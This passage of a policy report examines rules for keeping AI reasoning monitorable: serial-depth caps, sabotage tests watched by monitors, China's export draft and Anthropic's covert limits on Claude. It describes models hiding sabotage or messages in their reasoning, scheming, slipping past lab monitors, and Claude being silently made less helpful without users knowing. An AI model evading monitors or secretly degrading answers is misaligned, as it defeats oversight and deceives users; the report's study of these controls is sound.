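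Engels and colleagues make a good case that DiffusionGemma is about as transparent as Gemma 4 today. But they warn that the result may depend on how Google trained this model, and that a lot of further training for correct answers could make the vectors more opaque. Redwood still classifies the design as deep, and expects tools for reading internal vectors to work less well as models grow. The evidence also came from a finished model, so a regulator who accepted such evidence could no longer classify a design before training, which was a main advantage of the measure. Approving only the version that passes on the most likely tokens would be a compromise, since that version does as well on the tests, but it still passes on a mixture of tokens, which is opaque under Redwood's rules.

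### How far to trust the bounds

If the upper bound on a model's depth is under the cap, its true depth is too, but a bound over the cap does not prove a violation, because a shallower circuit may exist.

The size of the gap depends on who does the counting. For Gemma 3 1B, the calculator gives 5,728 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count by hand gives 4,490. Redwood gets 1,954 for the same model. Its gates can do several operations at once, and it packs pairs of 16-bit numbers together and runs normalization in parallel with other work. The count is

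22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest. That difference hardly matters for detecting a thousandfold jump, but it would hide a doubling caused by running a model's layers twice. A law would have to specify the counting method as well as the limit. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting the depth of a secret design as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

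Depth comparisons can mislead even when they use a single method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts on each token, are likely to be shallower than dense models, which use all their weights. This is plausible because experts work side by side, so extra ones add weights without adding many steps. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for their test design, which has 91 billion weights (11 billion active), and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But the test design had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and the researchers measured it on a much shorter text. Depth per layer is 146 for the test design and 235 for Gemma, and some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's extra normalization steps.

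The calculator gives the opposite result for Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues got a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion. They explain that the code sorts tokens by expert to save time and then restores the original order. The calculator counts this sorting even though it doesn't contribute to the true depth, so we can't tell from its raw figures whether experts reduce depth.

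Some of the steps counted in a model's depth are real but harmless. Each of the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performs two repeated normalizations of 100 steps each, which add 12,200 steps to the total. Each normalization handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it cannot hide reasoning. Redwood calls the model's high depth a flaw in the definition and says companies could justify leaving such steps out case by case. That seems reasonable for voluntary reports, but if a legal limit depended on depth, companies would have a strong incentive to argue for exceptions.

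### Who would use the measure

The main proposal so far is to report depth, with no set maximum. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), AI companies would regularly publish the rough range of depths across their strongest models. The range would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so that outsiders learn of a new design before a company commits to it. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, but not necessarily by seeing the designs, since interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and let third parties check their evidence about how readable the models' reasoning is.

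*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead proposes that developers disclose four indicators of the quality of the reasoning text and of how well monitors work. These indicators test behaviour, so they can reveal problems that measuring depth misses, but they are available only once a model exists.

Leading AI companies have endorsed the general aim through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until tools for reading a model's internals offer similar insight. The brief adds that other considerations may override this preference, so a company that found a cheaper latent design could adopt it without breaking any commitment.

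In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable designs, but each may fear losing to a competitor that does not. They argue that the remedy depends on the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up by keeping its design readable, compared with the benefit to society. The options are voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and they want governments to build the means of verification now, before the size of the tax is known.

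OpenAI's Astra model tested these norms in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI had looped part of the network. Looping can save computing power but moves some reasoning out of the text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability.

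Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is close to the kind of report Redwood wants, and it revealed little about the design, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that, even within that range, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. That increase would equal three to six years of growth at the usual rate, but a cap loose enough to permit ordinary models would probably have allowed it.

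### Risks that a depth limit leaves in place

In Astra's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Greater depth is one possible cause, but the training recipe can also make a chain of thought less revealing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the underlying model has lower perplexity, that is, when it predicts text more accurately. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought reveals. draganover (2026) compiles further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is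 bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

A developer can lower perplexity with better data or a wider model while barely changing the depth. It can also train a model to do several steps of reasoning in one forward pass without changing the depth at all. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. A cap on depth would address one cause of that trend.

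Under Redwood's rules, a chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary training turns it into gibberish. Redwood chose this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. Requiring legible text would also tempt developers to train the model to write clean-looking reasoning, which could make it less honest. A shallow model trained on a deep model's output may pick up skills it could not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, so Redwood wants companies to disclose this kind of training.

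Monitoring the chain of thought works best against harms that take long reasoning to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that monitoring will miss harms that don't need long reasoning, and a depth limit cannot change that. A depth limit also wouldn't slow AI down much, because better data and optimizers can raise capability without adding depth.

Groups of models are harder still to limit this way. Many copies of a model could work side by side and exchange internal vectors, for example by sharing the keys and values that attention has already computed. The longest chain of steps might grow only slightly while the total hidden computation grew with the number of copies. Redwood suggests also tracking the total FLOP of any group of models that communicate without readable text. But that total rises much faster than depth as ordinary models grow, so models that reason entirely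 in plain English would soon exceed a fixed cap on it.

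## Position three: regulate scale, activity or behaviour instead

A whitelist has to describe every technique it permits, and a depth cap does not restrict better data or better optimizers. A rule could avoid both problems by leaving out the design and setting conditions on a finished model's test performance, its size, or what people use AI to work on. A developer who went from 32 layers to 40 would then not need to know whether the architecture had changed.

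### Behaviour: commit to test results

The LessWrong discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens with a proposal of this kind. Neuralese is a nickname for latent reasoning. The proposal starts from the risk reports in which AI companies argue that their models are safe enough to use. Those reports rely mainly on the claim that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor noticing. Difficult sabotage takes long reasoning. Today's models have to write that reasoning down, and they are poor at controlling what they write.

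On this view, a new design is bad only to the extent that it helps a model hide sabotage. Defenders of such designs usually say they won't help, for example because better tools will let auditors read the vectors. If they are right, they should be able to show it in tests. Companies would therefore agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks unnoticed, even after a serious effort to bring out its full ability. In each test, the model has an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, while a monitor about as capable as the model watches. The test measures whether the model could get away with sabotage, regardless of its inclination to try. The monitor may use any interpretability tool (a method for reading a model's internals) that the company uses in practice.

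A company whose model did too well at hiding could improve its monitoring until it could catch the model again, or undo the change that had made the model harder to read. The proposal would start with a modest step, perhaps a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement.

This proposal would also cover dangers that a rule about designs misses. Larger models can do more reasoning per token without writing any of it down, even if nobody changes the computational graph. One supporter therefore describes the proposal as partly a cap on capability, since scaling could continue only as long as monitoring kept up. DiffusionGemma would also be easier to judge, because officials would have to decide only whether monitors could catch it misbehaving, not whether its blended vectors count as readable.

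A behavioural rule still has to define when an old test result expires. Suppose a company tests the 32-layer model and then runs its middle eight layers twice, so that the old result no longer covers all the hidden computation. To be safe, the company could retest after any change in the weights or any change in architecture under the full-function definition. Such a strict definition would be burdensome in a whitelist, but here it would only require another round of tests.

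### Why tests alone could overstate safety

The main reply is that tests cover only a few known kinds of behaviour. A readable chain of thought can also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. A company that judged a latent design by its test scores alone could lose this information without any score getting worse.

The reply also doubts that companies would apply the rule honestly. The tests come after staff have spent months on a model and have strong reasons to release it. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, which even the proposal calls probably the trickiest question. If the model fails to qualify, going back to the old design means repeating a very expensive training run. The reply predicts that companies would instead do a little more training to "fix" the problem, then argue about whether it worked.

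One response in the thread is that it is easier to get a new design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it than to ban it on suspicion. This is true if the evidence arrives in time. But a new design might perform no differently at first and only speed up later improvement. Suppose an ordinary model and a latent one can both solve, without writing anything down, problems that take a person 4 minutes. If the ordinary design gains 1 minute with each generation and the latent design gains 3, there is no difference to detect in the first generation. By the fourth, the figures are 7 and 13 minutes, and the company may have built its software and chips around the new design.

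The reply therefore suggests combining a commitment on architecture with one on monitoring. Ruling out latent designs would remove one source of pressure on the tests and give interpretability research more time. It might also make models less likely to scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Companies could promise to disclose test results rather than to reach a score, and an outside party could check the methods and the unredacted data. Companies could then include experimental tests that are too unsettled to be used for deciding whether a model may be used.

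The combination looks better than tests alone, at least while monitors depend on readable text. Its drawback is that if some latent design were safe, no company would train the model needed to show that. It also doesn't fix weak monitoring in practice. Another commenter says that models have recently slipped past the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI in high-stakes cases. If a company's everyday monitoring is worse than the monitoring in its tests, a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

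### Scale: China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to their catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The changes would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). The draft lists a model's architecture alongside its weights, source code and optimization know-how, and restricts all four once the model is large or capable enough. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough: 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability.

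This avoids having to draw a line between architecture and recipe. An official does not have to decide whether a new way of routing tokens to experts counts as design or know-how, because the draft restricts both above any of its three thresholds and neither below all three. The 6.4-billion-parameter model from the first section is below the first threshold by a factor of roughly 1,300, so its owner could redesign it completely and export the result. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement.

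Size can still depend on the design. According to Rong, three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, so adding about 25% more layers would bring it to the threshold. In practice it meets the top-ten condition, but its developer has published the weights, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

Other entries depend on training data or performance. Large models trained on what China classes as core data may not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" need a licence. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that these rules apply to models of any size. Two models with identical designs could fall under different rules because of their training data. For AI agents, Rong reports that the draft would restrict planning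 technology that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the subtasks.

The catalogue restricts exports, not research inside China. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as a transfer, but selling access to it through an app or a programming interface does not. A Chinese company could therefore invent a new architecture, train it at ten times the threshold and offer it to users worldwide without an export licence for the model. Companies that publish restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence or similarly easy treatment. That would make little sense in a rule meant to slow research, because publishing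 a design spreads it quickly.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad.

The FLOP threshold restrains AI development less as training methods improve, which is the usual weakness of such limits. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says in the company's roadshow video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026) in *4 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*, that a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units of computation instead of 100. A model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 5 × 10²⁵, half the Chinese threshold, with no loss of capability. Brown adds that such multipliers build on one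 another.

The top-ten condition partly solves this, because it catches a strong model however little its developer spent on training. But an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, and officials have to choose whose ranking to use. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that the controls on some AI technologies had kept changing over a few months to follow the industry. The ministry promises further adjustments, and its spokesperson says in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that officials will remove technologies that are no longer advanced. That suits an export rule, which protects a lead over other countries, but a safety rule would have to keep covering a dangerous model after better ones had appeared.

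### Activity: Anthropic's limits on Claude

A rule can also restrict the work itself, whatever kind of improvement it produces. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison quotes the system card, Anthropic's description of the models' abilities and safeguards. In it, the company announced limits on Claude's effectiveness for "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pre-training pipelines, building the infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. The company said it did this because recent models can accelerate their own development.

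The three examples concern the training process and the hardware, so a rule about model architecture would not cover them. A limit on AI-assisted development could cover everything that a system like ASI-Evolve discovers, not only its new attention designs.

Anthropic did not plan to tell users when the limits applied. Claude would still answer, but the company would make it less helpful by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculation in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Changing the prompt or adding a steering vector alters the mapping from a user's text to the output probabilities without retraining the model. Under the full-function definition, Claude would therefore have had a different architecture for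 those requests, which few engineers would accept.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison quotes, criticized the exemption Anthropic had made for itself. He argued that the company with the best model would keep using it for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Howard said that a company that wanted to slow self-improvement should give others access to its best model but not use it for such work itself. He does not want to slow self-improvement, and was arguing that Anthropic's policy did not fit its stated aim.

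Anthropic walked the policy back after what Willison describes as widespread outrage from researchers. A public regulator could avoid Howard's objection by applying the same limits to every company and announcing them. It would still have to recognize frontier development from individual requests, which is difficult because a program that spreads training across a thousand chips may be used for a weather model or a language model. If the regulator judged by the size of the project instead, it would again need thresholds.

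### Four points in dispute

The three positions differ on whether permitted designs can be distinguished from forbidden ones in principle. Supporters of a depth cap can point to a mathematical quantity, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that designs with unbounded serial depth can be defined precisely enough to ban. Another considers "neuralese" too vague for binding rules that anyone could enforce consistently. A whitelist needs a separate definition for each technique it permits. If the same calculation can be written both as an approved design and as a forbidden one, a rule based on how engineers describe a model will fail, though a rule based on what the model computes may not.

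They also disagree about how much computation a developer needs to turn a permitted model into a restricted one. Requiring approval for large training runs protects little if a company can train an approved model and then convert it with a small fraction of the original computation. A behavioural rule is less vulnerable to this if the company retests the model after conversion. But a developer may train a model, even unintentionally, to do well on the tests without making it easier to monitor in use.

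People also disagree about how much progress would come from the work that stays unrestricted. If most gains come from data, optimizers and longer training, fixing the architecture will barely slow AI down. MIRI would regard that as failure because it wants to gain time, but someone who only wants to keep models readable would welcome it, because companies would give up little by complying.

Finally, a line should be clear enough that two officials with the same evidence reach the same decision. Counting parameters is easy, and counting FLOP is fairly easy with access to the training records. It is much harder to judge whether a technique matches an entry on a list, whether a vector is readable, or whether testers tried hard enough. Companies under commercial pressure will dispute these judgments, so a cruder measure that leaves less to argue about may work better than a more accurate one.

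## Whether architecture and training can be told apart mathematically

Developers can get the effect of some design changes by changing a model's training instead, so a rule that fixes the design but leaves the training free does not prevent those effects. A network with a single weight is enough to show this.

### One weight, two descriptions

Suppose a layer computes *y* = *m*·*w*·*x*, where *x* is the input, *w* is a weight that training adjusts, and *m* is a fixed multiplier the designer chose. One model has *m* = 2 and starts at *w* = 0.5, while another has *m* = 1 and starts at *w* = 1. Before training, both return their input.

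Plain gradient descent changes a weight by the learning rate η times the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with *y*, the gradient for *w* is *m*·*g*·*x*, and one step of training gives

*w* ← *w* − η·*m*·*g*·*x*

The output depends only on the product *u* = *m*·*w*. Multiplying both sides by *m* shows how that product moves:

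*u* ← *u* − η·*m*²·*g*·*x*

The multiplier *m* is squared because it scales both the gradient and the effect of any change in *w*. The factor η·*m*² is 0.4 both for *m* = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and for *m* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.4. Both models start at *u* = 1, so they give the same outputs at every step if they see the same data in the same order.

For example, if the input is 1, the correct answer is 3, and the loss is half the squared error, then *g* = *y* − 3. The first step moves *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 in one model and from 1 to 1.8 in the other, and both now output 1.8. After the second step, both output 2.28. Engineers could describe the difference between the models as either a design change or a change of learning rate.

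Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, give the general rule for networks of width *n*. They write each weight matrix as *n*^(−*a*) times the numbers that training adjusts, draw the starting values at random with standard deviation *n*^(−*b*), and set the learning rate in proportion to *n*^(−*c*). For any number θ, the whole course of training stays the same if

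*a* → *a* + θ, *b* → *b* − θ, *c* → *c* − 2θ

The 2θ corresponds to the *m*² above. Yang and Hu use the rule to check whether set-ups that look different in the literature actually differ. In one of their examples, a network with a multiplier of 1/*n* on its last layer and a learning rate that grows with width is the same as one that spreads the multipliers over two layers and keeps the learning rate constant.

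Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Doubling the gradients therefore leaves the step unchanged, so the multiplier changes only how much each step affects the output. Under Adam, the model with *m* = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 matches the one with *m* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.2. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) states that multiplying the multiplier by θ leaves training unchanged if the starting scale is divided by θ and the learning rate is divided by θ² for plain gradient descent or by θ for Adam.

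For Adam, the equivalence is exact only with further adjustments, all of them to the recipe. Adam adds a small constant ε to the number it divides by, and the constant matters less when gradients are larger. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) restores the equivalence by rescaling ε as well, which in the example means halving it for the model with *m* = 1. If the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, its strength must be divided by the same factor that multiplies the learning rate.

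### Multipliers that training adjusts

The model can also learn the multiplier. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) attaches a trainable scale to a whole weight matrix, or one to each row and column. Noise in the gradients makes a matrix grow while weight decay shrinks it, so its size settles at a level proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The trainable scales are meant to let the model learn the size from the data, instead of leaving it to be determined by the developer's settings.

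A constant learning rate cannot reproduce the effect of a trainable multiplier. If training adjusts both *s* and *w* in *y* = *s*·*w*·*x*, the product *s*·*w* moves by roughly η(*s*² + *w*²)·*g*·*x*, and the factor in brackets changes as *s* and *w* do. But an optimizer that tracks *s* and *w* separately can reproduce it. Velikanov and colleagues describe two implementations. An engineer can put the multipliers in the forward pass, which slows training by a couple of percent at most, or use only the combined matrix in the forward pass while the optimizer updates its two parts in the background. In both cases, the engineer can merge the multipliers into the weights after training, which leaves no sign of them in the finished model's design.

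Computers round numbers, so a mathematical equivalence can fail in practice. When two multipliers have the same effect, one can grow while the other shrinks without changing the output. Velikanov and colleagues found that this drift is harmless in exact arithmetic but makes training unstable in the low-precision number formats that developers use to save time. A little weight decay on the multipliers stopped the drift.

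### Replacing branches with altered gradients

Similar algebra can replace whole branches of a network. RepVGG is an image model in which each block runs three operations side by side and adds the results: a filter over 3×3 patches, a filter over single points, and a copy of the input. The extra branches help during training, and engineers then merge them into a single 3×3 filter. In *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) aimed to get the same benefit without building the branches.

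Take two branches with weights *A* and *B* of the same shape and fixed scales α and β. Their combined output is the same as that of a single layer with weights *W* = α*A* + β*B*. If *G* is the gradient for *W*, the gradients for *A* and *B* are α*G* and β*G*. One step of gradient descent on the two branches therefore changes the sum by

−η(α² + β²)*G*

The single layer follows the same path if it starts from the same sum and its optimizer multiplies every gradient by α² + β². Scales of 1 and 0.5 give a factor of 1.25. A single branch with a scale of 2 gives a factor of 4, which is the ratio of the two learning rates in the one-weight example. In RepVGG, the single-point filter overlaps only the centre of the 3×3 filter, so reproducing the effect of the block's layout in a single layer requires a higher learning rate for the central weights than for the rest.

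This is exact only if each branch contains just one trainable operation, that operation is linear, and its scale stays constant. During training, a branch can't include anything nonlinear, such as batch normalization (rescaling by the statistics of the current batch of data). The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Ding and colleagues say their method extends to Adam-type optimizers, but the factor has to be different because Adam would cancel a constant multiple of the gradient.

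RepVGG doesn't meet these conditions because its branches contain batch normalization. The exact counterpart of the new optimizer is a simplified block with constant scales, which nobody needs to train. Ding and colleagues found good constants by training a small auxiliary model with adjustable scales, using about 0.18% as much compute as the main run. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

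| Model and optimizer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RepVGG-B1, with branches, ordinary optimizer | 78.41% |
| Plain model, altered gradients and starting weights | 78.47% |
| Plain model, altered gradients only | 77.42% |
| Plain model, altered starting weights only | 77.07% |
| Plain model, ordinary optimizer | 76.91% |

The plain model also trained about 1.8 times as fast as RepVGG. Its match with RepVGG was found by experiment and doesn't follow from the proof. Once RepVGG's branches are merged, the two models have the same design under all four working definitions, but they behaved differently when Ding and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 bits, a common way to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. RepVGG's accuracy fell to 54.55%, and the plain model's only to 75.89%. The branches had left RepVGG's weights more spread out, which an inspector who checked only the finished design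 would miss.

### QK-norm and QK-Clip

If attention scores grow too large, softmax gives nearly all the attention weight to one token, and training can become unstable. Developers can prevent this by changing either the model or the optimizer.

QK-norm is a change to the model. It divides each query and key by its root-mean-square size and applies a learned scale before multiplying them together. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, introduced QK-Clip as an optimizer step. After each update, the optimizer checks the largest score each attention head has just produced and shrinks that head's query and key weights if the score exceeds 100. In ordinary attention, if the largest score were 400, the optimizer would halve both sets of weights, which would cut every score in the head to a quarter of its value.

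QK-Clip adds nothing to the forward pass. Kimi K2 used it and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The model's largest attention scores stayed at the cap for roughly the first 30% of training, then fell on their own. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a later model that uses the same technique and checks the scores every ten steps.

QK-norm and QK-Clip serve the same purpose but are not equivalent. QK-norm largely removes the effect of a query's or key's length, so scores depend mainly on direction. QK-Clip keeps the lengths but limits the weights that produce them. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on models with 400 million parameters and found that QK-norm gave lower training loss and raised average test accuracy from 44.75% to 46.33%. With a deliberately excessive learning rate, training with QK-Clip broke down after 884 steps, while the QK-norm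 model kept improving. *DriveZero* (2026) found that converting a vision model for self-driving cars to a less precise number format caused a smaller average error with QK-Clip (0.004) than with QK-norm (0.032).

Adjusting learning rates alone can provide much of the benefit of QK-norm. A change in the keys affects the attention scores more when the queries are large, and vice versa. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) therefore lower the learning rate for the query weights as the key weights grow, and for the key weights as the query weights grow. In a model with about a billion parameters and standard attention, this method was as stable as QK-norm and about 10% faster to train, but its final loss was slightly worse. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so the gap in loss could differ in a full training run.

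Kimi K2's developers chose QK-Clip because they considered QK-norm inapplicable to their form of attention. That form saves memory by storing a compressed summary of each token and never writing out the full keys. Han and colleagues showed that the obstacle was in the usual code rather than the architecture. Normalizing a key means dividing it by one number, so the model can store that number next to the summary and apply the learned scale to the query instead. The scores are the same apart from rounding, and generating text takes less than 2% longer. An expert's statement that a technique cannot work with an approved design may therefore be true only of existing software.

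### Letting training choose the design

Training can also determine which connections a model has. A developer can add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them to zero. In the model of width 4,096, the feed-forward part of each layer widens each vector to 16,384 numbers. If training drives every outgoing weight to zero for half of those units, an engineer can delete them without changing any output, which reduces the layer's feed-forward weights from about 134 million to 67 million. The narrower width is a result of training, although the developer chose the penalty. If the weights are only close to zero, deleting the units changes the outputs slightly.

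Differentiable architecture search uses training to choose the operations themselves. An ordinary search tries designs one at a time from a list. DARTS, a 2018 method that partly inspired Ding and colleagues' search for constants, instead runs all the candidate operations at each connection and mixes their results:

output = Σ *p*ᵢ·*o*ᵢ(*x*), with *p* = softmax(*a*)

Here *o*ᵢ are the candidate operations and *p*ᵢ their shares. Training alternates between adjusting the numbers *a* by gradient descent and adjusting the ordinary weights. After training, the developer keeps the operation with the largest share at each connection. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping the smaller two changes the output, so the developer normally trains the chosen design again.

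The numbers *a* are weights, because training adjusts them. The architecture therefore stays the same under all four definitions while the search runs, even though the search selects a design. A regulator who approves the mixture in effect lets the developer explore every design it contains. But the search cannot select an operation that is missing from the mixture, so the regulator can still limit the possible designs by controlling the list of candidate operations.

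### Limits that no training can remove

Training only selects among the functions that an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. If no setting solves a problem, better data or a better optimizer won't help.

Complexity theory gives examples of such limits. Complexity theorists compare transformers with threshold circuits, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. A gate can take any number of inputs, so a long sum counts as one step, whereas it counts as many in opaque serial depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, while their size grows only polynomially with the input's length.

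*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that TC⁰ circuits can almost perfectly approximate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without a chain of thought. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such a transformer cannot solve graph connectivity for inputs of every length. Deciding from a list of roads whether any route connects two towns is an example of graph connectivity.

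A few more layers can make a large difference. One standard method for finding routes doubles its reach with each round. It starts with the towns that are within one road of each other, then works out which are within two, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 roads. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the depth stays fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial, which is impractical.

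A long enough chain of thought can replace the missing layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes proofs that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by tracking the machine's state and memory in its own tokens. A very short chain doesn't help. Merrill and Sabharwal bounded what a model can do with a logarithmic number of steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and their later paper tightened the bound to TC⁰.

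These theorems describe how requirements grow with the length of the input. A regulator cannot use them to determine whether a particular 32-layer model can handle a map of 1,000 towns, and a model that fails in the worst case may still get most ordinary maps right. The theorems do establish that depth is distinct from the training recipe.

### The cost of simulating another design

If a transformer can simulate any computer, it can also simulate any other neural network, including a forbidden one. Rules about architecture can still matter, because the simulation usually takes far too much computation to be a practical way around them.

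*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), by Giannou and colleagues, constructs a transformer that works like a simple processor. Its input has separate areas for a scratchpad, memory and commands. On each pass, the model copies the current command and the data it needs into the scratchpad and executes the command. A loop then feeds the result back in for the next command. The input must be large enough to hold the whole program and its data, and each command takes at least one pass through the network.

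A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a language model. The 6.4-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce a token. Suppose it simulates another model of the same size and writes one token for each operation it imitates. A single token from the simulated model would then cost

(1.28 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations

About sixty such tokens would take as much computation as a training run at the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement. A construction that uses the matrix multiplications the two models share would need much less computation. Closely related designs, such as softmax and linear attention, share enough algebra for developers to convert one into the other. The step-by-step estimate applies to designs with no such shortcut.

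The simulation also needs either a loop or a long chain of thought. The loop would count toward a cap on opaque serial depth. Under Redwood Research's rules, so would the chain of thought if its tokens encoded another network's internal numbers.

### Consequences for the four definitions

The table compares pairs of models. None of the differences changes the architecture under the family definition.

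| Pair of models | Relationship | Definitions under which the architectures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 2 with learning rate 0.1, and multiplier 1 with learning rate 0.4 | Identical training under plain gradient descent, apart from rounding | Full-function; also graph and shape if only one diagram shows the multiplication |
| Parallel linear branches, and one layer with altered gradients | Identical training under Ding and colleagues' conditions | Graph, shape and full-function during training; none after merging |
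| QK-norm and QK-Clip | Same purpose, different functions | Graph, shape and full-function |
| A model with half its feed-forward units at zero, and the same model without them | Identical outputs | Shape and full-function |
| A mixture of candidate operations, and the winning operation alone | Approximately the same outputs | Graph, shape and full-function |
| A fixed number of layers, and a number that grows with the input | Different abilities on long inputs, under standard assumptions | Shape and full-function |

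The exact equivalences cause more trouble for the full-function definition than for the others. Under that definition, two models can have different architectures even though they give the same outputs throughout training. A regulator could avoid this by merging fixed multipliers and parallel linear branches into the weights before comparing designs. Using those multipliers and branches would then count entirely as part of the training recipe. Opaque serial depth doesn't require this step because it doesn't depend on how the engineer wrote the program.

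Merging would let developers use these techniques without approval unless the rule also covered optimizers, which is a drawback for a regulator who wants to slow AI progress. Merging also cannot turn QK-norm into QK-Clip. A rule that froze the graph would forbid adding QK-norm to an approved model but allow QK-Clip, and developers would probably get much of the same stability from the optimizer.

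The line between design and training is firmest for depth, but only the shape and full-function definitions restrict depth. Even under those two, a developer can greatly extend what a model of fixed shape can compute by letting it write a longer chain of thought, which is not a change of architecture under any of the four definitions.

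## Mixture-of-experts: turning a dense model into a sparse one

Developers can also rebuild part of a finished model. A common method is to replace each feed-forward layer with several experts, which turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts, or sparse, model. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are both sparse.

### How the router works

Each sparse layer has a router, a small learned matrix that gives every expert a score for the current token. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores:

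output = Σ *p*ᵢ·*E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

Here *x* is the token's vector, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *p*ᵢ is that expert's share. Suppose a layer has eight experts, *k* is 2, and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Softmax turns these into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other six experts do nothing for this token.

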